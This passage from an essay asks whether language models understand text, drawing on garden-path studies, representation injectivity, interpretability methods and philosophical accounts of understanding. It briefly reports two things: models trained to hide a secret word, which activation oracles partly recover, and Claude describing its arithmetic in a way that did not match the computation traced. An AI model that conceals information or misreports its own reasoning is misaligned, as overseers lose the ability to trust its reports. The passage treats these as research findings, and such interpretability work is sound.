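Ding then replaced the vectors at "the deer" with vectors from a version in which a comma after "hunted" rules out the wrong reading. Across nine models, this removed about 63% of the effect on average, and nearly all of it in the two largest (32 and 70 billion parameters). Replacing the vectors at "ran into the woods" removed none of it. Those later vectors carried the corrected reading and made the models better at predicting the next garden-path sentence. So both readings remain in the context, the abandoned one at "the deer" and the corrected one after it.

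A statement can also affect a model's predictions after the text explicitly corrects it. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of the models, the first sentence raised the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by a factor of about 2 to 10, compared with a text in which Thursday was the day of a dinner.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested whether people and models end up with the wrong interpretation of garden-path sentences by asking questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" People answered 37.0% of these questions correctly, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. The comparison favors the models, because people saw each word for less than half a second. The scoring is also debatable. Amouyal and colleagues counted "yes" as wrong, but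 they acknowledge that the strict answer is "not necessarily", because the man may well have been hunting that deer. Their paraphrasing task largely avoids this problem, and the models also did worse on garden-path sentences in that task.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on other difficult structures. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and o1-preview, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. They are also weak evidence against understanding in general, because people who understand English make the same mistakes.

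A model also need not commit fully to the first reading of a garden-path sentence. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, examined two small models partway through such sentences and found internal features favouring each reading active at the same time. The models did not reuse these features when they answered follow-up questions about the sentence. Keeping both readings active might help explain why the turning point of a garden-path sentence surprises models less than it surprises people. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that models predict where readers will slow down, but not by how much.

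### The whole prompt comes before the first word of the answer

Even with the mask, a model computes all the positions in a prompt in parallel, layer by layer, before it produces the first token of its answer. It then adds tokens one by one, and each new position can draw on everything before it. If someone asks "Where was Ana?" after the sentence, the answer can use both "fished" and "flooded". But the model's vectors for the sentence can't depend on the question, because the question comes later.

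In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested a simple remedy, giving the model the same prompt twice in a row. Every word in the second copy comes after the whole of the first. In February and March 2025 they tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without letting them write out any reasoning. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. In one test, the model received a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help, so the extra length did not cause the improvement.

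When the models reasoned in writing first, repetition made little difference. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because written reasoning often starts by restating the question. Repeating a long prompt in full takes a lot of computation, and *PARTREP* (2026) gets a similar benefit by repeating only selected tokens. A wrong answer that disappears when the prompt is repeated is little evidence about whether the model can understand the text, because the model was able to use the words but had computed some vectors before it had read the later words they depended on.

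### Keeping the text is not yet understanding it

All this adding and averaging almost never loses information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, the map from a prompt to the vector at its last position is injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different vectors. That single vector therefore determines the whole prompt.

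The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that give the two prompts different vectors. Weights chosen at random will therefore miss the set where the vectors coincide. The result still holds after training, because a training step can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

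Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They then recovered the text from the vectors by trying candidate tokens at each position until one produced a match. With GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. This method needs the vectors at every position. The last vector alone is enough in principle, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

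The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, which seems to matter only when the rounding is severe. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no coinciding vectors at full precision or when it rounded the internal vectors to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits. The theorem also applies only to inputs made of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a transformer can give the same output for different inputs if it receives arbitrary vectors instead. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small change to the proof extends the theorem from the internal vector to the model's next-token probabilities.

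These results are compatible with those of Feucht and colleagues, whose linear probes could no longer recover the pieces of "northeastern". Linear probes can detect only information laid out in a simple way. The theorem guarantees that different texts produce different vectors, but the difference may be too small or tangled for such a probe to detect.

The theorem also covers an untrained transformer with random weights. Such a model produces gibberish, yet its last vector determines the prompt just as surely as a trained model's does. Preserving all the information in a text, as an encrypted file also does, is therefore not enough for understanding it. Beckmann and Queloz start from the view that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and a state can preserve "fished" and "bank" without connecting them. In the toy case, the connection appears when the vector at "bank" moves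 from (1, 1) to (1, 2.30).

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure part of the difference. It calls information about the right answer "available" if it is in the model's internal state and "used" if it is in the model's output, then divides the used amount by the available amount to get a number between 0 and 1. If the prompt can be recovered from the internal state, however, the state contains as much information about the answer as the prompt does, even in an untrained network. Researchers who estimate the available information with a probe are measuring how much of it a simple predictor can read. Anyone who explains understanding through internal representations therefore has to specify how the information must be arranged, because its presence is almost guaranteed.

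### Is a row of vectors too simple for language?

Klein argues that transformers represent text in the wrong format for human-like language. By "format" he means the structure of a representation, as opposed to what it represents. A list puts items in a single order, while a tree can group them into phrases and put phrases inside other phrases. Cognitive science suggests that people need a format at least as rich as a tree to process sentences. Klein thinks the residual stream of a decoder-only transformer is at most a list, mainly because of the causal mask.

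Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but only the later words reveal this. Someone who builds a tree can go back and attach "fish" differently, but a transformer cannot, because its vector for "fish" is the same in both sentences. Klein concludes that transformers don't process language as people do. He suggests that they model the text they learned from, by tracking the states of a simple abstract machine that could have produced that text.

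Klein published this as an unfinished draft that he was "not entirely happy with", though he stands by the general argument. He also admits a gap in the argument, since a later position could hold a description of the whole structure so far, which would allow a tree without changing the earlier vectors. But he sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, and he thinks longer texts would require too much of the later positions.

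The gap seems large enough to defeat the argument from the mask. Programmers often build trees from records that can't be changed, with each new record pointing back to older ones. Similarly, the vector at "rod" could encode that "fish" was a verb without any change to the vector at "fish". A later position also doesn't have to hold the whole structure, because attention can retrieve information from earlier positions in every layer.

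There is also evidence of suitable mechanisms. Busigin and Pinter found that, at the last piece of a word, the model combines information from the earlier pieces with that piece's own. This is a small example of building a larger unit without changing its parts. In Ding's experiments, a probe could tell from the vectors at a noun whether it was a subject or an object, with 96% to 99% accuracy. A noun's grammatical role is its relation to a verb, not just its position in the text, and Ding's replacements showed that later predictions depended on that role.

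The mask and a second layer are enough to make token order matter, even without position encoding. Part of Klein's case is that, apart from the mask, the basic operations ignore order, so a position is affected by which tokens came before it but not by how they were arranged. This is true of a single layer, but in the second layer the vectors at earlier positions already differ according to what preceded each of them. For example, the vector at "fish" contains information from "cats" in "cats eat fish and" but not in "fish eat cats and".

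Klein could reply that having information about a syntax tree is different from having the tree itself. He similarly argues that a picture of a graph carries the same information as the graph but doesn't support the same operations. A probe that separates subjects from objects doesn't show that a model can nest phrases to any depth.

Sentences such as "The dog the cat chased barked" test this more directly, since one can keep adding clauses in the middle. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) found that models' accuracy fell steadily with each added level of nesting. People scored 83% with one level, 67% with two and 39% with three, then rose to 72% with four. One would expect a steady decline from a system that handles nesting only approximately. But people have trouble with these sentences too, and nobody concludes that people lack trees, so the decline alone can't establish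 that transformers lack them.

Even if Klein is right about the format, it would follow only that transformers differ from people. He compares the two to hummingbirds and butterflies, which evolved long tongues separately because both feed on nectar. He thinks language models produce text without understanding it, but adds that people often do too. To conclude from the different format that transformers lack understanding, one would also have to show that understanding requires the human format.

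## What has a model worked out about a text before it answers?

Even an untrained network's vectors preserve the text, so finding information in them proves little about what the network has worked out. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. Its researchers try to find out whether a network has made a fact explicit, such as that Ana was beside a river, and whether the network's answer depends on that fact.

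### Probes and directions

The simplest tool is the probe. To build one that identifies the meaning of "bank" from a model's vectors, a researcher collects sentences in which earlier words make the meaning clear, labels each one "river" or "money", and records the vector *h* at "bank". The researcher then fits a list of weights *w* so that the score *w* · *h*, the sum of the products of matching entries, is high for river sentences and low for money sentences. If the score also separates the two meanings in new sentences, their vectors differ consistently along the direction of *w*.

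Many researchers think that models store most of what they register as directions in a vector space. On this linear representation hypothesis, as Beckmann and Queloz explain it, a model registers a feature more strongly the further its vector extends in that feature's direction. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, extending further can mean that the text describes something louder. For an entity such as the Matterhorn, it means roughly that the text gives more evidence that the Matterhorn is involved. One vector can extend in many directions at once, so a model reading about a tall, pyramidal peak can register tallness, pyramids and mountains together.

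We may learn little about a model from a successful probe. Sentences about rivers mention fish more often than sentences about money, so a probe trained to tell them apart may have learned to detect mentions of fish. Even if the probe detects the intended difference, the model may produce its answers without ever using the direction the probe found.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that handles text on every subject needs many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store the extra features in directions that are only almost at right angles.

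Suppose a two-dimensional space has to represent three senses of "bank": the riverside, the financial institution and the tilt of an aircraft. Their directions can point 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. When only the river feature is active, with a strength of 1, the readings along the other two directions are −0.5. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes both, leaving only the river reading. When river and finance are both active at strength 1, each reduces the other's reading to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Beckmann and Queloz think this is usually the case, since a text about the Eiffel Tower rarely needs features for quantum physics.

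Larger spaces have room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are usually within two degrees of a right angle, and there can be millions of directions with every pair within five degrees of a right angle. But superposition is still only a working hypothesis, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to caloric, the fluid physicists once used to explain heat.

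If the hypothesis is right, no single entry of a vector stands for one feature. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on vectors recorded from the model. It approximates each vector *h* by a sum *ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*s are directions from a long learned list and the *f*s are their strengths, which are never negative. A common version of the training minimises

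‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a direction most strongly and labels that direction.

The resulting list of features depends partly on the researchers' choices. If they choose a longer list, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has a principled way to choose between the lists, and suggests that there may be no single correct one, just as biologists can study an animal as organs or as cells. Autoencoders can also pick up statistical artefacts, and researchers can mislabel the features they find.

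### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz recount three tests of this feature. The first was for sensitivity, or whether the feature became active whenever the bridge came up. It became active for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and even for pictures.

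A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would also have passed that test, so the researchers tested whether the feature was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. It reached its highest values only when that bridge was present. Similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it weakly at most.

Both tests establish only a correlation. To test for causation, the researchers used steering, which means pushing a model's vectors along a chosen direction while it runs. They fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," instead of saying that it had no physical form.

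The feature never comes near that value in normal use, so the experiment shows that the feature can control an answer but is weaker evidence about how much ordinary answers depend on it. Switching the feature off while the model answers an ordinary question about the bridge would test this dependence more directly.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They trained a substitute for its feed-forward layers, made up of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. The substitute is imperfect and takes the original's attention patterns as given, so a graph is only a hypothesis about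 the original. They tested the graphs by changing the features in Claude itself.

Claude completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed a two-step route to that answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features for answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes at once.

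They also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs shared groups containing 27 features, 20 of which were active in all three languages. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made Claude give a synonym in whichever language it was using. This swap needed about six times the features' natural strength, which makes it weaker evidence than the Texas swap. The shared features were mainly in the middle layers and were linked more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

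In a third experiment, Claude continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there led Claude towards "habit" instead, and it changed the earlier words in the line to fit. Doing this at any other position had no effect. In 25 other poems, inserting a word's feature at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

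These examples show what one model can do, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues chose successful cases to report, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found the model choosing rhyme words in advance in only about half of the poems they examined.

### Unspoken steps in larger models

In 2026, Anthropic researchers extended this work to larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for words that a model is inclined to use now or later. It adds one matrix to the formula for next-token probabilities:

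lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here *h* is a vector from a middle layer. The matrix *J* estimates how a small change to *h* would affect the last layer's vectors, at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. The result is a ranked list of words, often including some that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked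 out the number, and that the "ant" direction did not change the answer simply by containing a little of "6".

The same researchers showed that a model can hold information and use it for only some purposes. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all three cases, so reading the lens alone would not have revealed which answers depended on it.

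The paper also gives a reason to be careful with probes, because most of what its probes detected had little direct effect on the answer. The researchers built probe directions for unspoken steps such as "China", and split each one into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

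The lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and the researchers describe it as incomplete. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a digest on the forum LessWrong, reports that outside researchers have replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, so those claims aren't unique to Claude.

### What flooded?

To understand Ana's sentence, a model has to register a woman, a riverbank and a flood. It also has to attach the flood to the bank and the fishing to Ana, which researchers call binding. Beckmann and Queloz describe how attention could do this in the phrase "A scared, winged creature". At "creature", an attention head whose query matches the keys of adjectives would copy information from "scared" and "winged". The model would then give continuations such as "darted" a higher probability than "debated".

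Other heads may link pronouns to the words they stand for. In "Ana fished from the bank until it flooded", a query at "it" could match the key at "bank" and carry the riverside sense forward. But the model can't determine at "it" what the pronoun refers to, because the sentence might continue with "got dark", in which case "it" refers to nothing in particular. The causal mask prevents later words from changing the vector at "it". The model can first connect the bank with the flood at "flooded", where attention can draw on both "it" and "bank".

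This account of pronouns is a proposal, and Beckmann and Queloz don't report an experiment on it. As related evidence, Ding found that later predictions depend on the grammatical role encoded at a noun. To test the account directly, a researcher could replace the vectors at "bank" with vectors from a sentence about a boat, then ask the model what flooded. If the model answered "the boat", its answer would depend on those vectors. But the model might have bypassed the pronoun, because attention can reach directly from the question to "bank". To show that the model had resolved "it", the researcher would have to get the same result by changing only the vectors at "it" and "flooded".

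### Translating vectors into sentences

Probes find only what a researcher has thought to look for, and the Jacobian lens gives single words. Newer methods train a second language model to describe the first model's vectors in full sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called activation oracles, to answer ordinary questions about another model's vectors. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. From prompts that did not contain the word, the oracle identified it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model.

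A fluent description of a vector can be based on something other than the state it is supposed to describe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one such problem, text inversion, in which the oracle (the model describing the vectors) reconstructs the original text from the vectors and answers from that. The oracle can also rely on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found both problems in earlier methods. On a standard set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% both when it read vectors from a copy of itself and when it read just the text.

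Li and colleagues then trained one model on biographies of invented people and had a second model, which had not been trained on them, describe the first model's vectors. The second model got none of the facts from the biographies right. When they trained only the second model on the biographies, its descriptions included these facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the type of question, even though the first model had no information about them.

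The secret-word experiments are harder to explain away. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one describing model to three models that had different secret words but were given the same text. The describing model produced a different answer for each. The text and the describing model's own knowledge stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference.

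That experiment used a natural language autoencoder, a method introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One turns a vector into a short description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. They are trained to make the second vector close to the first, and the reconstructed vectors captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals.

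Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Long before the answer began, the descriptions indicated that the model was wrongly treating the writer as a native Russian speaker, a conclusion nobody could have drawn from the prompt. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

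They also tested whether the descriptions are connected to what the model does. In the description of Claude's vector at the end of the line about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, then converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the two to Claude's vector changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

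The descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations that are not in the text. Claims are more reliable when they are about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur at several positions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, limited the growth of such errors by changing the training goal.

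A model may sometimes have worked out more about a text than it can report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own vectors than when it read the text. But the model that wrote the descriptions may have done some of this inference itself. Longer training also made some kinds of description less informative, even as the vectors reconstructed from the descriptions kept improving.

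Knowing what a vector contains may not tell us why the model gave a certain answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested which changes to the prompt removed odd answers. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a small program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They asked another AI model to predict the effect of such changes. It did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them.

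### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings about the inner workings of language models into three tiers of understanding. The lowest is conceptual understanding, which a model has when it connects many descriptions of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, through a single feature.

The second tier is understanding the state of the world, which means connecting features the way facts connect the things those features stand for. Feed-forward layers make many of these connections. In a simplified case, the first matrix combines features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one for the whole bridge. If that feature is strong enough to pass the function between the two matrices, a large weight in the second matrix activates a feature for "in San Francisco". This tier also includes tracking changes, for which Beckmann and Queloz draw on models trained on board games.

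The third tier is principled understanding, in which a compact rule replaces many separate facts, as happens in grokking. Small networks have learned such a rule for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

The higher tiers coexist with memorised fragments and rough shortcuts, sometimes within a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues found this mixture when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

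The feature for the memorised fact was also active outside that exercise, in astronomical tables and in journal citations, where it helped Claude predict a year of publication from a volume number. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanisms carry out a given task, instead of assigning the whole model to one tier of understanding.

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that the features are about anything. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that a system which predicts text well must have internal states that correlate with whatever produced the text. But the width of a tree's rings also correlates with past rainfall, and nobody concludes that the tree thinks about rain. Williams and colleagues add that this gap is easy to miss because researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction in the model and for what that direction supposedly represents. Someone who labels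 a direction "Golden Gate Bridge" may seem to have settled what it is about, when it might represent only the ways people write about bridges.

Interventions answer part of this objection. When researchers replaced Claude's Texas features, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, whereas a tree doesn't use its rings as a record of its age. The change is good evidence that the model uses the features to stand for U.S. states, and some philosophers hold that the right kind of use is enough to make something a representation. This won't satisfy a sceptic who thinks a representation of Texas needs some further connection to Texas itself, because all these experiments tested only what happens between a prompt and an answer.

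## Can understanding be defined as closeness to an ideal representation?

Interpretability experiments can show what a model's vectors contain and which of them affect its answers, but not how much of this is enough for understanding. On the similarity account, a system understands an input if its internal representation is close enough to an ideal one. Moore (2022) expresses this view in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* when he asks whether a system, given a stimulus, will "reproduce an internal representation similar enough to that intended".

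Moore contrasts this with two other views. The first is understanding-as-mapping, in which understanding language means connecting its forms, such as written words, with their meanings. Its proponents often imply that only humans have access to the meanings. Moore rejects this view because he doesn't think that meaning is separate from how we use words. The second is understanding-as-reliability, in which a system understands if others can count on it to respond correctly, whatever is inside it. This is a version of the ability account. Moore accepts that a system with enough data and parameters could become indistinguishable from a person over a text channel, but he thinks we couldn't learn from its reliability what produces understanding.

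Moore gives the example of two people exchanging messages. If Alisha writes that she is unhappy and Bowen asks why, she doesn't need to look inside his head to know that he understood. People assume that other people represent things much as they do, and the assumption usually works. Moore argues that we can't assume this about a chatbot, so we may have to look inside it.

### The definition and its four choices

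Written as a formula, Moore's definition is that a system *S* understands an input *x* when

sim(*r*ₛ(*x*), *r*∗(*x*)) ≥ θ

Here *r*ₛ(*x*) is the internal state that the input produces in *S*, *r*∗(*x*) is the ideal representation, "sim" measures how alike the two are, and θ is the threshold. Applying the formula to a model requires choosing all four first.

The definition must first specify which internal state is compared with the ideal, including its word position and layer. In "Ana fished from the bank until it flooded", the vector at "bank" can represent the riverside but not the flood, because the causal mask blocks information from later words. The vector at "flooded" can represent both. The layer matters because the vectors for an ambiguous word's senses are furthest apart in the middle layers. The comparison must also concern how the state arranges its information, not just which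 information it contains, because even an untrained network's last vector determines the whole prompt.

Moore's word "intended" suggests that the ideal is whatever state the writer wanted to produce. If the sentence is the colleague's joke about Ana's lunch breaks at the office, a reader who pictures a grassy riverside is far from that ideal but very close to another, the state of a competent reader who has never heard of Ana. A third ideal is a representation of what really happened, which would differ from both if the colleague was mistaken and only the car park flooded.

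Using a competent reader as the ideal may look circular, because deciding who is competent seems to require a definition of understanding. In practice, researchers would choose people who give good answers. A defender of the similarity account can reply that definitions often develop this way. People identified gold by its colour and weight long before they could define it by its atoms, and they could then discover that some yellow metal was not gold.

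How we measure closeness can change the result even in a simple case. In the earlier toy example, each vector has one number for finance and one for rivers, and attention moves "bank" from (1, 1) to (1, 2.30). Suppose the ideal is (0, 1), which is all river.

| Vector at "bank" | Cosine with the ideal (higher is closer) | Straight-line distance from the ideal (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention: (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
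| After attention: (1, 2.30) | 0.92 | 1.64 |

The vector's direction is now closer to the ideal's, but the distance between them has grown because the vector has become longer. Researchers who compare real models use more elaborate measures, but they also have to choose which kind of closeness to measure.

If closeness is measured by cosine similarity and the threshold is 0.9, the model counts as understanding "bank" after attention but not before, while at a threshold of 0.95 it never does. The vectors don't determine which threshold is right. Philosophers have faced the same problem in deciding how much a person must know about something to understand it.

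### Ideals made of knowledge

In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) holds that a person has maximal understanding of a phenomenon if their knowledge of it is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected. The closer someone comes to this, the better they understand the phenomenon. Many other philosophers have instead started from the least that understanding requires and worked upwards.

Kelp uses a case about litmus paper to explain why understanding requires connections between beliefs. A man knows that a liquid turned blue litmus paper red, that acids and only acids do this, that the liquid is an acid, and that this is why the paper changed colour. But he learned each fact from a different source in a different language, and he hasn't yet put them together. Kelp thinks he understands little, and would still understand little if he knew every other fact about the event in the same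 disconnected way. To understand it, he has to base some of his beliefs on others. For example, he must base his belief that the liquid is an acid on the facts that the paper turned red and that only acids do that.

According to Kelp, the threshold for understanding depends on the task that matters in the context. We can truly say that someone understands if they know enough to succeed at that task, assuming they have any other skills it requires. In his example, a person understands the geography of Scotland by the standards of a primary school, but not by those of a committee hiring a professor of geography.

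Khalifa (2017), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, defines ideal understanding by comparing how well people understand. One person understands why something happens better than another if, other things being equal, they grasp more of the correct explanations and of how these fit together, or if their grasp is more like scientific knowledge. Someone has ideal understanding if it is logically impossible for anyone to understand better. For Khalifa too, how close to the ideal someone must come depends on context. He says that his understanding of why his car moves is good enough on the road but not in a repair shop.

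Like Moore's definition, Khalifa's comparison with scientific knowledge measures a person or system against a standard. But as Hubert and Malfatti (2023) complain in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Khalifa doesn't really define scientific knowledge, so the standard is unclear.

Philosophers also disagree about what belongs in the ideal. In an earlier paper, Khalifa argued that it consists of knowing a good, correct explanation. Kelp replies with the case of a student who learns the correct explanation of why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, then hears Aristotle's view that heavier ones fall faster. She can't tell which is right until she learns of Galileo's thought experiment, in which someone ties a light stone to a heavy one. On Aristotle's view, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than either stone because together they weigh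 more. The student now understands falling better, although her explanation is the same as before. If Kelp is right, an ideal representation of a subject has to include what is wrong with the alternatives.

Hubert and Malfatti want an ideal that is closer to what scientists do. They propose five necessary conditions for ideally understanding a phenomenon by means of a theory:

- The theory represents the phenomenon accurately enough.
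- The theory is intelligible to the scientist, who can use it and knows what the world would be like if it were true.
- The scientist can extract enough truths from it.
- The scientist has reasonable grounds for endorsing it.
- It fits with the rest of what the scientist accepts.

They ask only for enough accuracy because good theories contain deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that molecules exert no forces on one another, which is false of every real gas. A physicist who knows which parts are simplifications can still learn the truth about real gases from it. The last condition explains why Newton's contemporaries could use his theory of gravity expertly and still understand less than they might have. The theory conflicted with their conviction that bodies act on each other only by contact.

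These conditions are hard to combine into a single distance. Khalifa describes one person with a very accurate explanation but a weak grasp of the evidence for it, and another with a less accurate explanation but a firm grasp of its evidence. There may be no general answer to which of them understands better. *Explicating objectual understanding* similarly judges understanding by how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well they can justify their commitment to it. Since "sim" gives one number, anyone who adopts the formula has to decide how much each of these counts.

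### From knowledge to vectors

Philosophers usually take knowledge to require true belief, and whether language models believe anything is controversial. Chen and colleagues suggest that accounts like Kelp's could be extended to machines by replacing knowledge with representations that have similar causal or explanatory content but need not be beliefs. The similarity account can be read as making this substitution, but it leaves out some of Kelp's theory.

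One loss is that a lucky guess can count as understanding. Kelp imagines a woman who makes up a detailed story that happens to be true, in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. Kelp says the story doesn't improve her understanding of elephants, because she doesn't know that it is true. On the similarity account, she understands because her representation matches the facts. A defender could avoid this result by requiring the representation to have the right causal history, as some philosophers discussed by Chen and colleagues do.

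Connections are also harder to capture. For Kelp, two beliefs are connected when a person holds one because of the other. A vector at a single position and layer can represent both an acid and a red piece of paper without showing whether either influenced the other. Lindsey and colleagues found the steps Claude takes from "Dallas" to "Austin" by tracing features across layers, so a faithful version of Kelp's ideal would have to compare whole computations instead of single vectors.

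Khalifa explicitly sets aside the understanding of language because he is interested in why things happen. A person can perfectly understand a sentence that is false or that they have no reason to believe. The ideal for understanding a sentence therefore need not be accurate about the world, and most of Hubert and Malfatti's conditions do not apply. Those conditions become relevant if we ask whether a model understands a subject such as rivers.

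### What the definition explains

The similarity account explains why understanding comes in degrees, because similarity does too. A reader who knows Ana was by a river but not what flooded has a representation closer to the ideal than a reader who thinks she was fishing from an office.

This definition also explains what is wrong with an enormous look-up table like Block's, Moore's extreme case of reliability without the right internal states. Moore can say that the table doesn't understand because nothing inside it resembles the ideal. Someone who defines understanding purely as ability must either accept that the table understands or find a question it gets wrong.

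He says the same about a person who blurts out a correct answer without thinking. Somebody half asleep who hears "Where was Ana?" and mumbles "river" is right, but hasn't pictured the scene or connected the question with the sentence. A thermostat does have an internal state that represents the temperature, but this state is nothing like a person's.

A trivial change can make the table satisfy the formula. Suppose an engineer adds a column containing a copy of the ideal vector for each input. The machine finds the right row, loads the vector, and prints the stored reply without using the vector. By the formula, this machine understands every input, even though the new column has no effect on what it prints.

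### Does the right representation guarantee reliable behaviour?

Moore says that reliability is necessary for understanding and that the right representation is sufficient for it. Together these claims imply that anything with the right representation must be reliable, a consequence he doesn't discuss. A single system that had the representation but behaved unreliably would prove at least one of the claims wrong.

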